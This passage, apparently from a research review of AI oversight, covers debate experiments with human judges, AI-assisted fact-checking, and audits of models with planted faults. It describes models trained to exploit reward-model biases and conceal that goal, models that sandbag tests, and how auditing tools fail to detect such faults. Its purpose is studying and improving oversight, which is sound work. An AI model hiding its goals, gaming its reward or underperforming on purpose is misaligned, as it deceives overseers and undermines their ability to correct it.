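| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 results depend on how often the adviser is right. People ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong (calculated here from details reported by Rahman and colleagues). If they behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be about 72% accurate, slightly better than with debate. An adviser that could choose its own side might well be right that often. According to *Confirmation bias*, no published test with human judges had yet shown an oversight method beating a modern AI adviser that chose its own side.

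Debate looks better for catching errors. When the adviser was wrong, people were right only 37% of the time, compared with 70% overall in the debates. This comparison assumes that a model produces equally good arguments whether researchers assigned it a false answer or it made its own mistake. A model that made its own mistake might argue more convincingly for the wrong side and less convincingly for the right one.

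The advantage of debate also depended on people's prior beliefs. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was 15 points higher after a debate than after a session with the single adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was less than five points and could be due to chance. A study that recruited only one of these groups would have given a misleading estimate for the other.

The two groups in Carro's study started from different levels. The debate group began below 50%, so its score would have risen even if the debate had only made people give up their beliefs and guess. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% come from roughly 90 and 80 people, judging by the percentages, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence that debate beats a single adviser than a significant difference between the groups would be.

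In this study, people who read a debate about the same question they had to answer were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Carro and colleagues also tested language models as judges. One model improved from 85% to 90%, and another fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Researchers who had used models in place of human judges could therefore have reached very different conclusions about debate, depending on which model they chose.

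### Evidence without the AI's verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a larger comparison of different kinds of help. People checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A separate fact-checking AI searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. Overall, the AI was 88% accurate, compared with 75% for people. The researchers therefore looked at the 280 sentences the AI was least certain about. It was right on only about 60% of these, and people did better.

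The study tested nine versions of the AI's output and an unaided group, with about 72 people in each. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Only the search results with selected quotations clearly improved on this, at 73.3%. They helped when the AI's verdict, which this group did not see, was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out in overall accuracy.

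One group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, which amounts to a debate with one turn each. They did about as well as people without help, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments, or one turn may have been too short for either side to expose the other's mistakes. Rahman's debates had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

The best kind of help also changed over time. When the team returned to the same pool of participants later, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score now made people less accurate. Practice is the likely reason, though less able participants may also have dropped out. After a single session, the team would have recommended the quotations without learning that their benefit could disappear.

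Written critiques have also had limited success. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier test in which CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI output, did better than individual people. However, people who worked with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

### Finding a fault in the model itself

In all of these experiments, people judge whether one answer is right. An auditor instead has to find out whether something is wrong with the model itself, such as a habit of flattering users or a hidden goal. This requires studying the evidence about the model closely, as the bank employee must when checking a loan model for illegal attributes. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary model, so researchers can't tell whether an auditor has missed one. If they plant a fault, they can check whether the auditor finds it.

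In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a fault deliberately trained into a language model. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this goal. Four other teams, who did not know the goal, then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without access failed.

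The outcome is much clearer than a trust rating, because each team either names the hidden goal or doesn't. But four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99% (calculated here). And because only one team lacked the training data, its failure could be due to the missing data or to the team itself. To show reliably that a tool raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, researchers would need about 39 teams with the tool and 39 without it, which is more than 230 skilled auditors at three or four per team.

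Auditors in such an exercise also know, or can guess, that something is wrong, so they will keep looking after an ordinary reviewer would have stopped, and they may treat every oddity as a clue. If every model has a fault, the exercise also does not penalize a team for being suspicious of everything.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) deals with the second problem by including harmless models. Teams of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), on which tests, and how sure they were. To win outright, a team had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and every harmless one a probability of at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the team's evidence at least 4 out of 7 for clarity, which makes a lucky guess less likely to count. These rules penalise both missed faults and false alarms, but a result of "win"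 or "no win" doesn't show how close a team came. With so few teams, researchers should also report the probabilities for each model.

Researchers can also avoid telling participants that faults have been planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos on their own and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Real users get the same kind of general warning. This approach suits routine review but would be harder to use in an audit, since auditors are usually hired because someone suspects a fault.

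### Why an audit needs a comparison without tools

A team that finds the fault with a new tool might have found it without the tool, just by talking to the model. *AuditBench* shows how much this matters, although its auditor was an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent because human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models, and the agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

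With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another tool altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered model often reported faults it didn't have, which led the agent to investigate them. Without the chat-only comparison, 22.3% would have looked like a modest success for the honesty tool.

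The scoring was lenient because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The models also kept any faults they had before the researchers changed them, and an agent got no credit for reporting one.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The way researchers plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosing it. On this harder type, most tools made the agent less successful than chat alone. Nobody knows which type, if either, resembles a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training.

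Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied natural behaviours instead. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent pick out strange responses and edit the prompts to find the cause. One model, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

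The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. All three tools had helped to find planted faults in earlier work, but none improved the predictions here. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted fault often shows up internally as a concept that isn't in the conversation, so it stands out. The cause of a natural error is usually something already in the prompt, and the tools rarely showed how it led to the behaviour.

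This is a strong reason not to assume that success with planted faults will carry over. The comparison isn't direct, though, because the task changed along with the type of fault. Finding an unknown behaviour differs from predicting the effect of a proposed edit, and the agents may already have been able to infer from the conversation most of the information the tools could provide. The results are also weak evidence about human auditors, who might use the same tools better or worse.

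The natural cases could help fill that gap. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars, and the edited prompts give auditors a measured outcome to predict. Researchers could give human auditors a mixture of natural behaviours, planted faults and models with no planted fault, and assign the tools at random. They could then compare how well the tools work on natural and planted faults with the same people.
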